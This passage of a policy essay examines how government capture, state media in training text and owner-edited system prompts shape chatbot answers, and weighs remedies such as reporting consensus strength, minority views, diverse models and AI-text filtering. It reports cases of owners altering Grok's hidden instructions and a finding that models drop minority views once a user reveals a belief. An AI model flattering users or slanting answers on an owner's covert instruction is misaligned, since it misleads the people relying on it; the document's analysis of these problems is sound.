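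The guidance that implements the order is milder. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the order's example of a dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for basic documents about each model and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the model's hidden instructions and for any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory purchasing policy based on the guidance. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing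 contracts.

No agency seems to have used these terms to change an answer about science, but one could try. An official could report a model for telling users that vaccines do not cause autism, on the grounds that the CDC no longer considers that statement evidence-based. The company might then change only the version it sells to the government, which would limit the effect on the public. Or it might change the public version too, to avoid maintaining two.

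### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models that it neither regulates nor buys, by publishing large amounts of free text. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open collection of Chinese training text for passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

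To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on the state's scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than before in almost 80 per cent of cases. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English and had people compare the answers without knowing which was which. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

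Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more favourably models also described the government in the local language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons. Commercial companies keep their training data secret, so the experiment with Llama may not reflect how they train their models. The models in the published study are old, but Messing, one of its authors, repeated the main tests on current ones and reports that the pattern holds.

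The danger is much smaller in English, where official text has far more competition. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in a large web collection in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. But state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of the collection over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all pages. Much of the recent change in their share of state-media pages happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text. State media can have a far higher share in smaller languages, and supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages.

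A source that makes up a small share of the training text can still influence a chatbot's answers when the chatbot searches the web. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from one country's state media shifted its answers towards that country's claims. Articles from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

There is less evidence on scientific questions. A small additional study by Waight and colleagues, covering official vaccination schedules in 59 countries, suggests that health agencies can influence models in the same way, especially in languages that few other countries use. A captured health agency might have more influence over answers in Hungarian than the CDC has in English, because fewer foreign articles would contradict it.

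### Owners who change the instructions

Companies can change their models' answers faster than any government can, because they write the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An executive at xAI, Musk's company, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed the line. That May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change, and started publishing the instructions.

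In June 2025, after Grok cited two left-leaning publications, Musk told it publicly that its sourcing was terrible and that an update was coming. The instructions published in early July told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

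Google's mistake had the opposite political slant. In 2024 it suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Trump's order cites this kind of error as a reason for its rules. Users noticed both companies' mistakes because the results were absurd. An instruction to prefer one health agency over another would produce ordinary-looking answers, so it might go unnoticed for years.

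### Choosing whom a model should follow

A regulator could try to prevent such interference by giving companies a fixed list of institutions to follow. An American list for vaccines drawn up in 2024 would almost certainly have named the CDC, and hardly any scientist would have complained. On 19 November 2025, every compliant chatbot would have started telling parents that vaccines might cause autism. The regulator could then have removed the CDC from the list, much as the educational website History of Vaccines updated its autism article with other authoritative sources within a week (History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?*). But a regulator who answered to the same president as Kennedy would have been much less likely to make such a change.

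Leaving the choice to companies would probably have worked better in this case. A company could have kept the earlier answer, and the fear of lawsuits would have encouraged it to. But it could also have adopted the new wording to protect its government contracts, without telling anyone why. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' answers about political figures vary with the region the models come from, so companies are not neutral arbiters. Some are at least open about their choices. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that its developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses alternative views. That decision is reasonable, but it lets a company decide which country's writing counts. Voters can remove a government that misuses a health agency, and a court suspended Kennedy's change to the hepatitis B schedule.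 Voters and courts have little control over an AI company's choice of sources, and users can switch to a rival only if they notice a problem.

A third possibility is for models to follow research from around the world instead of any one agency. This gives the clearest answer in the CDC case, because scientists in several countries, with different governments and vaccination schedules, had looked for a link and found none. No single minister could have changed their findings. But someone still has to decide which researchers count, as in the dispute over airborne COVID-19. On its page, the CDC cites studies as support for further investigation, and the health department is now funding more. A model that counted papers would become less certain as the new studies appeared, whatever their quality.

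Developers cannot reliably detect capture by distrusting every institution that suddenly abandons an established position. That rule would have led a model to reject both the CDC's revision and the Academy's withdrawal of its peanut advice. Both institutions cited a lack of evidence, but dozens of studies had tested the link between vaccines and autism, whereas almost no evidence supported keeping peanuts from infants. To tell the cases apart, a model has to assess the studies itself, which goes beyond deferring to an authority.

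### Emergencies and published lists

Naming an authority in advance still has advantages in an emergency. If a chemical plant catches fire, people need to know at once which roads are open and whether to stay indoors, and a chatbot that weighed rival opinions could get someone killed. The emergency services have information that nobody else has, and they partly decide the answer because they close the roads, just as election officials decide where polling stations are.

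This argument is much weaker for scientific claims made during an emergency. Chinese officials in January 2020 and the WHO that March both made authoritative statements about how the coronavirus spread that were wrong. A sensible rule could require chatbots to relay official instructions during an emergency without requiring them to endorse the underlying science. The rule could also expire automatically, as the American purchasing guidance does, so that a government would have to justify renewing it.

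For other questions, a list of several institutions is harder to capture than a single one. Suppose each health body has a 10 per cent chance of capture over a decade. A model that follows one body has a 10 per cent chance of following a captured one. If the model instead gives the answer supported by at least three out of five bodies, the chance that captured bodies control the answer falls to about 0.9 per cent, provided the captures are independent. If one government runs three of the five and captures them together, the chance rises back to 10 per cent. The list therefore needs bodies from different countries, and ideally some that do not depend on government money. In the CDC case, such a list could have included the WHO, the American Academy of Pediatrics and several European agencies, and the majority answer would have stayed the same.

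Following the majority of institutions can guard an AI model against the capture of one of them, but not against an honest mistake that most of them share. The WHO and the CDC were both slow to accept that COVID-19 was airborne. A model following the majority would have ignored the first institution to change its position, which would have prolonged the error.

Publishing the list would help with both problems, because researchers could object to a missing institution and journalists could ask why one had been removed. It would also show governments and lobbyists which institutions were worth capturing, but they can probably guess most of them already.

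## Answers that report minority views and the strength of consensus

When most institutions share a mistake, a chatbot that repeats it could limit the damage by also reporting how many experts agree, how good their evidence is and what their best-informed critics think. In 2003 such a chatbot might have advised the pregnant patient to keep peanuts from her child, and added that no trial had tested this advice. She would probably have followed it anyway, but the nursing student or the journalist might have wondered why nobody had run a trial.

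### Five things an answer can convey

An answer to a disputed question can include what most experts think, how many of them think it, how good the evidence is, what the best-supported minority thinks and why, and what finding would change the answer. Two earlier cases show why one of these cannot replace another.

| | Peanut advice in 2003 | HIV and AIDS in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What most experts think | High-risk infants should avoid peanut | HIV causes AIDS |
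| How many think it | Probably a large majority | Nearly all |
| Quality of the evidence | Very weak, with no randomised trial | Strong, from haemophilia patients and drug trials |
| Best-supported minority view | Eating peanut early may build tolerance, as similar feeding does in laboratory animals | Recreational drugs cause AIDS, which the haemophilia studies contradict |
| What would change the picture | A trial comparing early feeding with avoidance | Untreated infected patients living as long as uninfected ones |

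A reader who saw only the top two rows would have had little reason to trust one claim more than the other. Miller's conditions for a trustworthy consensus imply that even the share of experts who agree can mislead if those experts all trained in the same speciality.

Experts can also disagree when there is plenty of evidence. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used the views of a panel of leading American economists, 38 per cent of whom agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, while 36 per cent disagreed. Economists had studied minimum wages for decades, but a chatbot that reported only the split might leave the impression that nobody had studied the question.

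### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. Under guidance from 2010, evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement is low, medium or high. On these scales, the peanut advice would have had limited evidence and high agreement.

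The IPCC then combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into one level of confidence, from very low to very high. This loses information, because "medium confidence" can mean that experts agree on limited evidence or that they disagree despite having a lot of it. A chatbot should quote both ratings when the IPCC gives them.

GRADE, the most widely used scale for rating evidence in medicine, does not measure agreement among experts. Reviewers describe their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, are too small, or involve different patients or outcomes from the ones in question. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.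 They can raise the rating of an observational study if, for example, the effect is very large.

The panel that writes a guideline then decides whether to make a strong or a conditional recommendation, and a strong one can rest on weak evidence. In 2014 Paul Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in WHO guidelines that used GRADE rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were probably sensible, since a cheap treatment that might save a life can be worth recommending before anyone has tested it well. But a parent who hears only that the WHO "strongly recommends" something cannot tell whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

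### Counting papers as votes

Some research tools try to measure agreement automatically. Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, has a meter that shows how many of the top results answer a question with yes, no or possibly. Another tool, scite, sorts citations by whether they support, contrast with or merely mention the cited paper.

These displays are useful for finding papers that disagree, but a count of papers is a poor measure of the evidence. Suppose a treatment works, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the meter counts trials that miss the effect as "no", the chance of a "yes" majority is about 5 per cent with ten trials and about 2 per cent with twenty. More trials therefore make the count more misleading, even though combining the data from all twenty would almost certainly reveal the effect.

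The number of papers supporting a view also doesn't show how many experts hold it, because one productive laboratory can publish ten papers while a sceptic publishes none. Scientists rarely criticise a paper when they cite it, so a mistaken paper can look almost unopposed. The makers of scite reported in 2021 that about 1 per cent of citations contrasted with the cited work.

*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a claim-checking system that reports agreement by source instead of giving one total. It compares PubMed (an index of medical research), Google and Wikipedia, and its language models' confidence was highest when all three agreed. Readers can see which sources disagree. But the three often draw on the same institutions, so their agreement may add little evidence.

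### What people take from a consensus figure

The largest test of telling people how many experts agree, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), involved 10,527 people, mostly urban and well educated. Some read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group did not. Before reading anything, participants estimated the figure at about 85 per cent on average.

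The message raised estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 68 per cent of the control group. It had much less effect on people's own beliefs. Belief that humans are the main cause rose by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above only about 54 per cent of the control group. Support for public action hardly changed. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* disputes even the small effect on beliefs, citing a partial replication in which consensus messages did not influence beliefs about climate change.

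People therefore seem to learn what experts think without simply adopting it. This is mildly reassuring about entrenchment, but most adults already have an opinion about climate change, and a parent who has never thought about infant allergies might give much more weight to hearing that 97 per cent of experts agree.

A third group in the 27-country study also read that 88 per cent of IPCC authors surveyed consider climate change a crisis. Participants in this group raised their estimates of both figures. Readers can apparently distinguish between the two numbers, although the additional one had no further effect on their beliefs or worry.

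Adding a minority view is riskier. Koehler showed 393 people the percentages of economists who agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. In one example, 93 per cent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 per cent disagreed. On statements with this kind of support, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

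Koehler found a similar but small effect with film reviews. In one experiment, participants estimated the overall scores of highly rated films at 90.0 out of 100 when they saw only the counts, and at 88.4 when they also saw the best and worst reviews. He did not test scientific questions. He also gave each side one comment, which is the layout most likely to create false balance. Showing comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side might reduce the effect, but he leaves that for others to test.

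### How people respond to uncertainty in AI answers

Experiments suggest that signs of uncertainty in AI answers change how much people trust an answer more reliably than they help people judge it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested 4,927 American adults and found that coloured highlighting showing the AI's confidence made people trust its answers less, whether that confidence was high or low. However, everyone who saw the high-confidence colour also saw the low-confidence one, so the result does not show the effect of high confidence alone. Links to references raised trust even when the links were broken or the references were invented.

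Hedging has a similar drawback. Earlier research described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedged answers made people less likely to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate, presumably because they rejected good advice along with bad.

Other warnings seem to have little effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants' trust in pieces of advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whatever disclaimer came with the advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

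A careful answer may even increase deference. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated a statement, read an AI's response and rated the statement again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. When the AI sounded unsure, people more often moved away from its position, sometimes because they had misread it. An answer with all five elements would be detailed and moderately confident, so readers might find it more convincing than a flat assertion.

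Companies seem to have little reason to fear that balanced answers would annoy their customers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 political issues, including abortion and gun control. Responses with one short paragraph for each side lost less than 10 per cent in approval compared with responses that took the reader's own side. But these issues depend on values, and the study measured approval rather than accuracy. Giving each side equal space is reasonable for abortion but would be false balance on whether HIV causes AIDS.

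A model's uncertainty is different from uncertainty in the science, since a model can be confident that experts disagree or unsure of a fact that every expert knows. Models also express their own uncertainty badly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. A chatbot should therefore base its description of the strength of evidence on published ratings such as GRADE, where they exist, rather than on its own confidence.

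### Covering the range of reasonable positions

Researchers call an answer *Overton pluralistic* if it covers the whole range of reasonable positions on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for this kind of coverage. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 questions about politics and values, and grouped people who agreed with one another. Participants then rated how well eight models' answers represented their views. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered.

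On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33. The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.39 across all the questions. Pooling their answers would raise the score only to 0.69, so a user who consulted all eight would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. Models that people had judged more politically neutral tended to score slightly lower, perhaps because bland answers avoid giving offense but represent few people's views.

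Another benchmark breaks real online discussions into separate claims and counts how many a model covers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer claims once a user revealed a belief, which is another effect of flattery. Models may therefore be least likely to mention a minority view to the people who most need to hear it.

These benchmarks do not measure whether answers cover the range of views among specialists, which is what matters for expert error. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a claim to cover people's views means little unless it specifies which people. They found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four used the views of a general population as the standard. For a question about the cause of a disease, the relevant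 people are the researchers who study it. An answer could include every opinion held by the public and still omit one held by a third of those researchers.

### Two answers about Alzheimer's disease

The cause of Alzheimer's disease makes a good test because most researchers lean one way, serious critics remain and patients have decisions to make. A flat answer to the question of whether a build-up of amyloid causes it might read:

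> Yes. Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. This leads to tangles of another protein, tau, and eventually to the death of brain cells.

An answer with all five elements might read:

> A build-up of the protein amyloid-beta probably causes Alzheimer's disease, at least in part. Most researchers think it helps to start the disease, though there is no reliable recent count of how many agree. The evidence is strong for a rare inherited form, caused by mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid, and weaker for the common form that begins in old age. Two drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline by roughly a quarter to a third over 18 months in large trials. They did not stop the disease, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the difference. A minority of researchers think that amyloid is a by-product,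 or only one cause among several, such as inflammation and damaged blood vessels. They point out that many older people have a lot of amyloid but no dementia, and that another protein, tau, matches symptoms more closely. The best test would be to clear amyloid from people years before they have symptoms. If they developed dementia as often as untreated people, that would be strong evidence against the amyloid theory.

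The flat answer would mislead a patient considering lecanemab, because she might expect a drug that clears amyloid to stop the disease. In the main trial of 1,795 people, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, and those on a placebo worsened by 1.66. Supporters of the amyloid theory cite that difference as proof that amyloid matters, while critics cite its small size as a sign that something else matters more. Both camps accept the result, so rating the trial's quality would not reveal their disagreement.

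The final paragraph of the longer answer has to be precise about the trials. In 2023 a trial of another drug, solanezumab, failed to slow decline in people who had amyloid but no symptoms. Supporters could reply that the drug slowed the build-up of amyloid but didn't clear it. The AHEAD 3-45 trial is a better test because it gives lecanemab, which does clear amyloid, to people without symptoms.

The least satisfactory part is the lack of a count of how many researchers doubt the amyloid theory. Most experimental Alzheimer's drugs now target something other than amyloid, but that doesn't show that most researchers doubt the theory, since a company can look for a second treatment without rejecting the first. Regular surveys like the one of economists would fill this gap cheaply in many fields.

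### Undeserved weight and ignored nuance

Koehler's results support the objection that minority views would gain more weight than they deserve. Suppose the majority of experts is right on 95 of 100 disputed questions and the minority on the other 5. If 2 per cent of readers switch to the minority view whenever they hear about it, 19 will switch to a wrong view for every one who switches to a right view. For people who need to act on the answer, reporting the minority view then does more harm than good.

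A chatbot can reduce the harm by separating what to do from what is known. It could have told the patient in 2003 to follow the Academy's advice unless her doctor disagreed, and then explained that the evidence was weak. It can also give the minority view a sentence or two instead of equal space, and describe the minority's evidence as critically as the majority's. Some harm would remain, because even an exact percentage did not fully protect Koehler's participants. On questions like HIV, where the minority's main claim has failed its tests, a chatbot should say so and explain which tests it failed.

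Another objection is that most people will ignore the nuance, and the experiments with disclaimers and explanations suggest that many will. Wording also affects how readers interpret the strength of a claim. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in 24 countries read the IPCC's probability terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. A chatbot should probably write "about nine in ten" rather than "a strong consensus" whenever a survey supports the figure.

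But the nuance can reduce entrenchment even if most readers miss it, because a few specialists can be enough to correct an error, as with the peanut advice. If one grant reviewer in a hundred notices that a recommendation isn't based on any trial, the longer answer may be worth the extra minute or so that the other 99 spend reading it.

### Which minorities qualify

Someone still has to decide which minority views to include. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use an existing definition, under which an answer is reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" behind it or if large parts of the population would accept it. The second criterion suits questions about values, but on factual questions any popular mistake would count as reasonable, including the belief that vaccines cause autism.

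A stricter rule for factual questions could require that at least two independent research groups have published original data supporting the view, that researchers in some relevant field are still working on it, and that no strong study has contradicted its main prediction. The table applies this rule to some familiar cases, using rough judgements about what was known at the time.

| Minority view | Data from two groups | Active researchers | Not contradicted | Result |
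|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause ulcers, 1979 | No | Hardly any | Yes | Wrongly excluded |
| Bacteria cause ulcers, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rightly included |
| Early peanut prevents allergy, 2003 | No | A few | Yes | Wrongly excluded |
| COVID-19 is airborne, July 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rightly included |
| HIV is harmless, 1987 | No | A few | Yes | Rightly excluded |
| HIV is harmless, 1997 | No | A few | No | Rightly excluded |
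| Amyloid is a by-product, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included, with the truth unknown |

Requiring original data excludes Duesberg, whose 1987 paper reviewed other people's results and reported no new experiment. He was an active researcher, so a rule that required only published work by active researchers would have let him in. Allowing researchers from any relevant field matters for COVID-19, because a rule limited to infection control would have left out most of the aerosol physicists.

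Both wrong exclusions involve ideas that hardly anyone had tested. This is a serious weakness, since a consensus can discourage the studies a dissenter would need to qualify. But dropping the requirement for data would admit too many cranks. The fifth element partly solves this, because a chatbot can point out, without endorsing either side, that nobody has compared early feeding with avoidance. That would have been enough to interest an allergist looking for a research project. It would have helped less with ulcers, because few people in 1979 knew there was anything to test.

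A government that wanted chatbots to mention a link between vaccines and autism could also try to manipulate the rule by paying two laboratories to publish supporting data. Groups with the same funder should therefore count as one, and the large studies that found no link would still exclude the claim under the third condition. But somebody has to judge whether those studies are strong enough, and models are still unreliable at this, so specialists would have to make the difficult decisions. Some of them would belong to the majority that the dissenter is challenging. If they publish the rule and their reasons, she can at least see which condition she failed and what data she would need to meet it.

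## Remedies beyond the single answer

A chatbot that describes minority views fairly still gives everyone the same description, and if it leaves out a correct view, hardly anyone will notice. Other proposals would change how many models there are, what they learn from, how people use them, or who gets funding to question the consensus. Researchers have tested only some of these ideas, mostly on small models, and nobody seems to have shown that any of them leads experts to correct an error sooner.

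### More providers and specialised models

If the problem is that models give much the same answers (premise 2), making their errors less correlated could help more than adding AI companies. At the error correlation that Spiro found between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and ten would be equivalent to only about 1.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 would make three models equivalent to about 1.7.

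Competition protects people from an owner who tampers with a model, because they can compare its answers with a rival's. But it does little about a mistake that appears in every company's training text.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a different kind of variety, in which each model learns from different text. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small language model. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled, redistributed and used for retraining, for ten rounds. A single copy trained on all the text predicted real Wikipedia text best at first, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four copies did best. With a larger version of one of the language models, sixteen copies did best.

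These models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and the test scored them on predicting text, not on being right. The researchers also divided the text at random. Dividing the medical writing of 2003 that way would have given every model some of the Academy's peanut advice.

Hodel and West suggest subsidising specialised models that learn from less common sources, and compare the subsidies to American support for minority-owned banks and tax exemptions for credit unions. A model trained on Israeli paediatric records might have given different advice about peanuts, but somebody would have had to know in advance that those records mattered. The local AIs that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled have the same weakness.

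### Training models to make different mistakes

Companies could also try to make their models' errors less alike. In their simulated prediction market, Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject specialist. This lowered the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation about as much but also made the answers less accurate. Even with the roles, the ten copies were equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

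Training models on separate data could do much better. Cohen and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no classification. If a model trained on one sample has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a particular case, three models, each trained on an independent sample, have a 0.8 per cent chance of all misjudging it. Retraining on the same sample helps only when the mistake came from randomness in training, which was not the problem with the peanut advice.

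Cohen and colleagues suggest that future training methods could penalise shared errors directly. Such a method needs an answer key, so it can reduce only the mistakes somebody has already recognised. A company could instead penalise all agreement, but its models would start to disagree about things experts have right, such as whether HIV causes AIDS.

### Marking AI text and giving it less weight

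Developers could weaken the feedback loop in premise 5 by giving AI-written text less weight in training, but first they have to recognise it. The EU's AI Act may help, because since 2 August 2026 it has required companies to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rules aim to reduce deception and impersonation, so any benefit to training data would be a by-product.

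A text mark is a pattern in word choice. Where several words would do equally well, a secret key makes the model slightly more likely to choose some than others, and a program with the key can detect the pattern. Paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, destroys the pattern, according to a Hungarian news report (Infostart, *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket*, 2026). Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text (covered in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026), but a developer filtering AI text out of its training data would need to read every rival's marks. The EU AI Act requires marks to be interoperable only where technically feasible (Mondaq, *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*, 2026).

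For unmarked text, developers have to use detectors that estimate from style whether AI wrote it. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos repeatedly trained two small models on mixtures of human and AI text. When they used all the text, the models got worse over the generations. When they favoured documents that a detector judged more likely to be human, the decline stopped. With equal amounts of human and AI text, favouring those documents worked even better than training on the human text alone, so some AI text seems worth keeping.

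Their best detector was right about 86 per cent of the time on unfamiliar kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of web pages contain AI text. If the detector is equally accurate on human and AI pages, deleting every page it flags would cut that share to about 5 per cent but would also delete about 14 per cent of the human pages. Detectors may do worse in other languages. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15 per cent of the non-English AI text.

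Even a perfect detector of AI text would miss much of the double counting, because it wouldn't catch claims that people had taken from AI and put in their own words. Tracing where each claim came from would be better, because ten thousand articles based on one Academy statement would then count as one source. No one seems to have published a test of this on a model's training data.

### Slower updating and wider searches

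In Acemoglu's model, an AI that updates slowly is safer because it learns less from beliefs it has already influenced. No regulator seems to have proposed limiting how quickly AI systems update, and a simple limit would also delay corrections. If a company retrained its model every three years, had just done so when the LEAP results appeared in 2015, and did not let the model search the web, the model would have kept giving parents the old advice until 2018.

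A company could instead retrain slowly on general text and deliver important findings to users quickly through web search. But it would be hard to decide what qualifies for the fast route. If every official announcement did, the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism would reach users at once. Limiting the route to new primary evidence would admit the LEAP trial and exclude the CDC's page, but it would also exclude the Academy's 2008 decision to withdraw its advice for lack of evidence. An exception for withdrawals would let the CDC's page back in, so somebody would still have to judge the studies.

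Wider retrieval is a more direct answer to premise 2, and web search already makes models' answers more varied. A chatbot could go further by searching for evidence against its draft answer and grouping pages that rely on the same source. The Cosmos Institute, an American non-profit that funds AI projects, has backed tools of both kinds. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists Bridge, a search engine for evidence and counter-claims, and its *announcing 80 new cosmos grantees* lists Sextant, which maps which claims are corroborated, contested or based on a single source.

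Grouping pages could mislead people in a new way. Suppose a search about peanuts finds eight pages that repeat the Academy's advice and two by independent critics. After grouping, there is one source for the advice and two against it. That is a fair count of sources, but a reader might treat it as a vote. A search for counter-evidence will also find something on almost every question. On HIV, for example, it will find Duesberg's papers.

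### Asking for the user's view first

A chatbot could reduce deference, and so weaken premise 1, by asking users what they think before it answers. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think for themselves, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that adopted one might lose customers to a rival whose chatbot answered without asking first.

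Cosmos has funded two projects along these lines. Benchcraft is a laboratory notebook that requires the scientist's own judgement before offering an AI interpretation, and Preference-First Medical AI asks about patients' values before recommending a treatment. Neither seems to have published results.

Asking for the user's view first also reveals it to the model, which makes it easier for the model to flatter her. The program could avoid this by hiding her view from the model until it has answered. A parent who has never thought about the question has no view to record, so the method would help her less.

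Grant reviewers are expected to form their own opinions, so a funder could require each of them to submit a score and reasons before consulting a model. The reviewers would then at least begin with separate judgements.

### Protected money for unpopular ideas

Premises 4 and 5 concern the supply of dissent and new evidence, which a funder can increase directly, for example by letting a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule a committee. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a version of this in a programme that also hides applicants' names.

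In the earlier example of five independent reviewers, replacing majority approval with this rule would raise the correct but unorthodox claim's chance of success from 32 to 92 per cent, assuming that a reviewer who likes the claim always rescues it. The rule would make no difference if all five relied on the same model, because they would never disagree.

Such a fund would attract cranks, and lobbyists would want to define what counts as dissent. The American health department's spending on further studies of vaccines and autism shows how public money can sustain a dissenting claim after dozens of studies have contradicted it. The fund could reject claims whose main prediction has already failed a strong test, but it would again need specialists to judge the tests.

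No large fund seems to reserve money for challenges to expert consensus as a response to AI. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, has come closest, with two programmes. The larger, which it launched with Cosmos in May 2025, offers $1 million in cash and computing credits for "truth-seeking" AI. Typical grants are $1,000 to $10,000, with a 90-day deadline for a working prototype (FIRE, 2025). The other, Free Inquiry Grants, has $250,000 for research on free speech and academic freedom, so it would not fund an allergist's test of official advice.

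Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* names 27 projects, including a public ranking of models by tolerance of dissent. Another project, Tianyi Alex Qiu's Martingale Training, aims to train models that avoid lock-in. Qiu is also the first author of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A martingale is a quantity whose next change nobody can predict from its past. A rational person's beliefs should behave like one, because if she expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident today.

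Cosmos Institute's *cosmos grants are back* says that early prototypes led to companies, research agendas, benchmarks that others adopted, and demonstrations for leading AI companies. Cosmos also lists publications at major conferences. None of these reported results shows that a tool made people defer less or helped a dissenter who was right. A $10,000 grant can pay for a prototype, but a trial like LEAP costs far more, and even the follow-up that measured fading opinions took ten months.

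### Public measurement

Regular public tests of AI models could show whether the other remedies work, though they would not fix anything themselves. Hodel and West want someone to monitor how similar models are, as an early warning of collapse. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets track the effective number of forecasters and consider disclosing which models are trading.

The choice of diversity measure matters a great deal. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models using two measures. The first was how much their answers differed in meaning. The second used a compression program, which stores two texts in less space when they share patterns, and adjusted for how often each character appeared. They then counted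 how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, beyond what chance would produce.

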